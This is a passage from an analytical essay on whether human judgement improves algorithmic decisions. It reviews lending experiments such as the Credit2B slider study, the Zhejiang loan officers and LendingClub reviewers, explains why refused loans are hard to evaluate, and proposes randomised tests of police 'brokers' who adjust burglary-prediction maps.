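None of these sources compares explanations from lenders with and without a legal duty to explain. The closest evidence comes from P9, an executive at an AI supplier in a region with lighter rules. He would expect regulators in a more mature market to ask how the model works, but he told Evite and colleagues, "I don't really get the questions." A legal duty therefore seems to prompt requests for explanations, but it is not the only reason people explain models. P6 built his translation layer to persuade colleagues,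 in a project under lighter rules than European banks face.

The law probably does most to make explanations faithful when it affects which model a bank chooses. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank described its method as logistic regression, "just simple", and Mwesigwa and colleagues note that Fair Isaac, which produces the American FICO score, has claimed to prefer simpler models because they are easier to explain and perform about as well. With a scorecard, the reasons for a refusal come directly from the points that produced it, so the bank doesn't need a second program to estimate them, though someone still has to choose the comparison group.

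When models are complex, the duty to give reasons could easily lead lenders to use standard explanations whether or not they are accurate. Applicants cannot see the model, lenders can take acceptable-sounding phrases from the checklist, and the CFPB has withdrawn the circular in which it told them not to rely on those phrases when they were inaccurate. Even an accurate notice does not control what staff say in person. The German loan consultants had a list of official reasons on the screen but turned the screen away from the customer.

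A validator could test the notices by taking 1,000 refused applications, improving the factors named in each notice to an average level, and running the model again. The validator would then repeat the test on the original applications, this time improving the same number of factors that the notice did not name. If the named factors raise the score no more than the others, the stated reasons do not explain the refusals. If the notice in the scorecard example named only the first two factors, raising them to the average of those who just passed would add 50 points, compared with 20 for the next two. If the notices are accurate, the named factors would usually raise the score more, although overlapping variables would blur the difference.

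The European Court's suggestion of telling people what would have changed the result also means that applicants can sometimes test the explanation without a validator. For example, a bank might tell a customer that she would have got the loan if her monthly debts had been €300 lower. If she reduces them by that much, applies again with everything else unchanged and is refused, either the bank has changed its model or the explanation was wrong.

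## Do human adjustments improve a lending model's decisions?

The case for brokers assumes that people know things that a model's predictions don't reflect. Nobody tested this for the Dutch intelligence officers' substitutions. Lending allows a better test, because lenders record whether borrowers repay.

The lending studies concern people who adjust a model's output, for example by raising the amount of a loan, but this is only part of a broker's work. Züger and colleagues distinguish this corrective role from an interface role, in which a person helps others use the system. A broker can be useful in the interface role without improving any predictions. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment on investment advice at a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over the AI's advice did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely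 to follow it than advice from the AI alone, especially for risky investments.

### A slider for half the lenders

Many suppliers let business customers pay some weeks after delivery, so they must decide how much each customer may owe them. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a randomised experiment with 428 such lenders, who had close to 500,000 customers between them. All subscribed to Credit2B, a credit information service whose neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time. The service turned this estimate into a score and a recommended credit line.

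On 30 November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider on their screens, set to the recommended credit line. They could move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw only the recommended number, as before. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The second group did not always follow the model either. Before the experiment, the amounts customers owed already differed from the recommended credit lines by about 50 percent on average, because some employers allowed exceptions. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and does not show how the model would have done alone.

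Lenders with the slider moved about 18 percentage points further from the recommendations than lenders without it. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

The main outcome was the share of the money owed that went from current to overdue within a month. Over the next two months, lenders with the slider did better on this measure, a difference Costello and colleagues describe as a 13 percent larger reduction. The coefficient is −0.130, which for a share would normally mean a difference of 13 percentage points, a much bigger effect. The direction of the gain is clear, but its practical size is not, because the paper does not give the average share.

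| Customers | Coefficient for overdue payments (negative is better) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.130 | Yes |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −0.178 | Yes |
| Private firms with social media accounts | −0.045 | No |
| Listed companies | −0.013 | No |
| Firms that borrow from many lenders | +0.249 | Only weakly |

Lenders' discretion helped with firms that have little public information about them. The lenders' files on these firms contain the kind of information salespeople pick up, such as a rumour that a firm has lost its largest customer. For listed companies and firms on social media, the lenders' knowledge added nothing measurable to the model.

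Discretion seems to have led to worse results with customers whom several lenders wanted. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly took more risk with these customers to win sales, and report that orders rose 68 percent more in the slider group. That figure deserves little weight, because the estimate is in logarithms and implies that orders nearly doubled relative to the other group, with a margin of error running from an increase of a few percent to an almost fourfold one.

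The experiment has other weaknesses. It followed payments for only two months, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sat on the service's advisory board. But the improvement also appears in an independent measure. Customers' scores from Experian, a credit agency whose model did not use Credit2B's lending data, rose by nearly three points more (out of 100) in the slider group. This suggests that the lenders already knew something about their customers that Experian's scores reflected only later.

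### Loan officers who can overrule the AI

At a lending company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers decided alone until 2020, and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided after seeing the AI's recommendation. The company brought people back partly because regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset a borrower's risk by setting a higher rate.

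The AI uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and has to record the reasons.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analyse 18,490 loans to small businesses that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers approved 161,846 yuan at 14.5 percent interest, while the AI recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2 percent. The researchers estimate an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan under the officers' decisions, against 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. Measured against the amount lent, the officers added about 0.2 percent on average, and they reduced the profit on about 43 percent of the loans.

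Even this small gain is uncertain. The officers approved credit lines 27 percent larger than the AI's and earned 9 percent more profit, and Chen and colleagues find that the difference in profit comes mainly from the size of the credit lines. A lender with limited funds might do better with the AI's smaller loans.

The profit under the AI's recommendations is also an estimate, since nobody made those loans. The AI would have refused about 61 percent of the loans that the officers approved. The researchers assume that the company would have lent this money to somebody else at the average rate. But they apparently also assume that the other borrower would have repaid as well as the real one, so the estimate leaves out any gain from the AI avoiding bad borrowers. This may not matter much, because the company almost always got its principal back.

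The more useful results show when officers did better or worse. The table shows how much each circumstance changed an officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.46 |
| The officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| An existing client or an acquaintance had referred the borrower | +0.22 |
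| The officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| The officer asked for data that the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| The officer and the borrower came from the same home town | −1.00 |
| The borrower also had loans from other institutions | −1.47 |

The officers improved decisions when they learned something from the conversation. One wrote that a client had a court case pending but was the plaintiff, which makes the case much less worrying. They made decisions worse when they went over complicated financial data, which the AI handles better, or when they had a personal reason to be lenient. The company had added to the pressure by putting up a large screen that showed every officer's approvals in real time.

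In July 2024, the company began to judge officers by how many of their loans defaulted as well as by how many they approved. According to Chen and colleagues, the loss on borrowers from the officer's home town then shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 points, and the gain from information about family support grew from 0.20 to 0.79. But officers began to do worse in the busiest hours, when there had previously been no loss. Incentives therefore seem to matter about as much as information. The company changed its rules for everyone at once, though, so another change that summer may have contributed.

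A manager could not use these circumstances to predict which overrides will succeed. Each one, even combined with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explains only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in the officers' contribution.

### Could an algorithm make the same adjustments?

If people adjust a model's predictions using information it lacks, another model should have trouble predicting their adjustments. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, tried to predict the adjustments managers made at a large American bank. The bank used a scorecard to rate the risk of business loans from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky), and a manager then set the final rating. The data cover 37,449 ratings of 4,414 customers between 2010 and 2018.

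The managers changed 45 percent of the ratings, making the loan look riskier in more than 60 percent of those cases. The researchers gave several algorithms the scorecard rating, the customer's financial figures and the bank's other information, including staff grades for things like the quality of the customer's management. The best algorithm, a random forest (which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees), matched the managers' final rating in 96 percent of cases.

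That figure includes the ratings that managers left alone, which are presumably easier to predict. But even if all of the algorithm's 1,535 errors were on ratings that managers changed, it would still have matched 91 percent of the 16,923 changes.

This suggests that the managers mostly worked from information already in the bank's computers. The staff's grades are human judgements too, but adding them and the other descriptive variables raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. If that is right, the bank could build most of what the managers contributed into a better scorecard. Harding and Vasconcelos go further, suggesting that the bank could process loans faster and more cheaply without managers, with very similar results.

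The 96 percent figure is open to doubt because the same customers recur in the data, more than eight times on average and in some cases more than 50. The researchers tested the algorithm on ratings it had not seen, but they do not describe keeping all of a customer's ratings together in either the training set or the test set. If the algorithm trained on seven ratings of a company, it could identify the company from its total assets and sales and repeat the usual rating for the eighth. It would then reproduce a manager's knowledge of the company without having learned how the manager reached it. A test on customers absent from the training data would settle this.

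The researchers also looked for managers with their own rating style. At a significance level of 5 percent, they found 14 of 328 whose ratings were unusually hard to predict, slightly fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would produce.

Above all, the study does not show whether the managers' adjustments improved lending decisions. Only 359 of the loans defaulted, and Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately left repayment out of their analysis. An algorithm that copies managers will also copy their mistakes. The managers may have improved greatly on the existing scorecard, even if a better scorecard could have done the same.

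### When to disagree

Newer experiments suggest that people help most when they rarely disagree with a model. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic decisions led to 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than decisions by people who ran the whole process. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

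In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had evaluators work with an algorithm to judge loan applications. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the algorithm was usually right and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they objected because the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors it highlighted, such as a refusal alongside a steady income and a clean record. Showing them the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it helped them disagree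 in the right cases. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

This is the best evidence so far that the Dutch officers were right to ask for the main reasons behind a red square. It is more encouraging than the test with retired police officers, perhaps because that test used a fictional assistant. More evidence may come from *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a trial registered to run from September 2025 to September 2026 that gives a random group of a bank's loan officers access to an AI assistant.

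### The loans nobody made

A refused applicant has no chance to repay, so a lender cannot easily find out whether the refusal was right. This selection problem affects every study that judges overrides by repayment.

Suppose that a bank receives 1,000 applications. It earns €1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €9,000 on each default. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

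| Model | Officer | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 700 | 35 |
| Refuse | Approve | 100 | 8 |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | Unknown |
| Refuse | Refuse | 100 | Unknown |

The bank can judge the overrides in the second row, where the officer approved 100 loans against the model's advice. Of these customers, 92 repaid and eight defaulted, so the bank gained €92,000 and lost €72,000, for a net gain of €20,000.

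The third row is hard to judge because the bank's records would be the same whether or not the officer was right to refuse those 100 applicants. If 20 of them would have defaulted, lending to them would have cost the bank €100,000 overall, so the officer was right to refuse. If only four would have defaulted, the officer's refusals lost the bank €60,000 it would have earned. Counting both kinds of override, the officer made the bank €120,000 in the first case and cost it €40,000 in the second.

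A bank that looks only at its approved loans will see a default rate of 5.4 percent (43 out of 800). Under the model alone, the rate would have been 6.9 percent in the first case and 4.9 percent in the second, so the bank cannot tell from its approved loans whether the adjustments reduced defaults. Banks face the same difficulty in judging the German risk analysts who decide the yellow cases.

A loan officer may refuse a loan the model recommended because of something the model missed, but also out of prejudice or a general distrust of uncertain predictions. For this reason, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a refusal against the model's recommendation as the most troubling kind of override. A refused loan leaves no repayment record, so a prejudiced officer can go on believing that the refusals prevented losses.

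In the slider study, the slider mostly changed how much a customer could borrow, so most customers still had a repayment record. The figures for late payments would not show the loss if a lender cut off a good customer entirely. But excessive caution cannot explain the result, because the lenders with the slider lent as much as before and to riskier customers. In the Zhejiang study, the company is not allowed to keep data on rejected applicants, so Chen and colleagues saw only approved loans. The company told them that officers rarely refuse a loan that the AI has approved. If so, the third row of the table would be nearly empty there, but nobody can check this without data on the rejected applicants.

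Changes to the interest rate are easier to judge than refusals, because the customer still gets the loan. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses data from LendingClub, an American lending platform that sent some borrowers to human reviewers at random. Reviewed borrowers received higher rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles, and the reviewers' increases predicted defaults that the algorithm had missed. A higher rate can also cause a default by making the payments harder to afford. The researchers used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate the two effects, and concluded that the reviewers had mainly recognised risk. They also think that some of the increases were simply caution.

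A bank could solve the problem directly by granting a random sample of the loans its officers want to refuse. In the example, it could lend to one in ten of the applicants in the third row. After ten rounds of 1,000 applications, it would have 100 such loans, enough to easily tell 20 defaults from four. If the officer was right, this would cost the bank about €100,000 and cause trouble for the borrowers who defaulted.

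### How to test police brokers

Police forces have the opposite problem. They can still count the burglaries in a red square that the broker drops, but if the broker keeps the square, a patrol may prevent the predicted burglary.

Suppose that, without extra patrols, there would be 20 burglaries in the squares a broker picked and 15 in those the model picked (invented numbers again). The police patrol the broker's squares and prevent eight burglaries. The records then show 12 burglaries in the broker's squares and 15 in the model's, so the model's list looks better even though the broker's squares would have had more burglaries without the patrols.

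For drug dealing, which the police mostly discover themselves, the error goes the other way, and whichever list the patrols follow will appear to be right. A test should therefore start with burglary. It could work like this:

1. Every week, before anyone plans the patrols, the police save the model's list. The broker submits another list with the same number of squares and hours, since a longer list would catch more burglaries by sheer size.
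2. A third list contains the places with the most recent burglaries. If neither the model nor the broker beats it, the police need neither for this purpose.
3. A lottery decides which squares on each list get extra patrols.
4. At the end of the week, the police count the burglaries in the squares that got none.

The last step removes the effect of the patrols, except where burglars move from a patrolled square to the next one. Police already leave risky squares unpatrolled when a list has more squares than their cars can cover, so knowingly doing the same in the lottery is less irresponsible than it sounds.

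Only squares that appear on just one of the two lists help to compare the broker with the model. If 60 burglaries happen in such squares, 35 in the broker's and 25 in the model's, that is only weak evidence that the broker is better, because two equally good lists would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With 350 and 250, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A single station might need years to record that many burglaries, so many stations would have to take part.

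The police could also assign lists to whole districts by lottery and compare the districts' total burglaries. The totals would include burglaries by people who just moved to another part of the district, and the comparison would show whether a list is useful as well as accurate. But it would need far more data. In the Amsterdam evaluation, the coloured squares contained 13.5 percent of burglaries, so even patrols that prevented half of these would lower the total by less than 7 percent. A better list would add an even smaller improvement.

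If the police have enough data, they should also compare individual brokers, who may differ widely in ways an average doesn't show. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm that advised them.

All this tests only the choice of squares. Intelligence officers also told patrols about locks, burglars' methods and the neighbourhood, which could help even if the officers chose squares no better than the model did. The police could test this by giving some patrols only the map, some only the broker's notes, some both and some neither. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, in which radiologists were given AI predictions and information about the patient's context separately. On average, only the context improved their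 performance.
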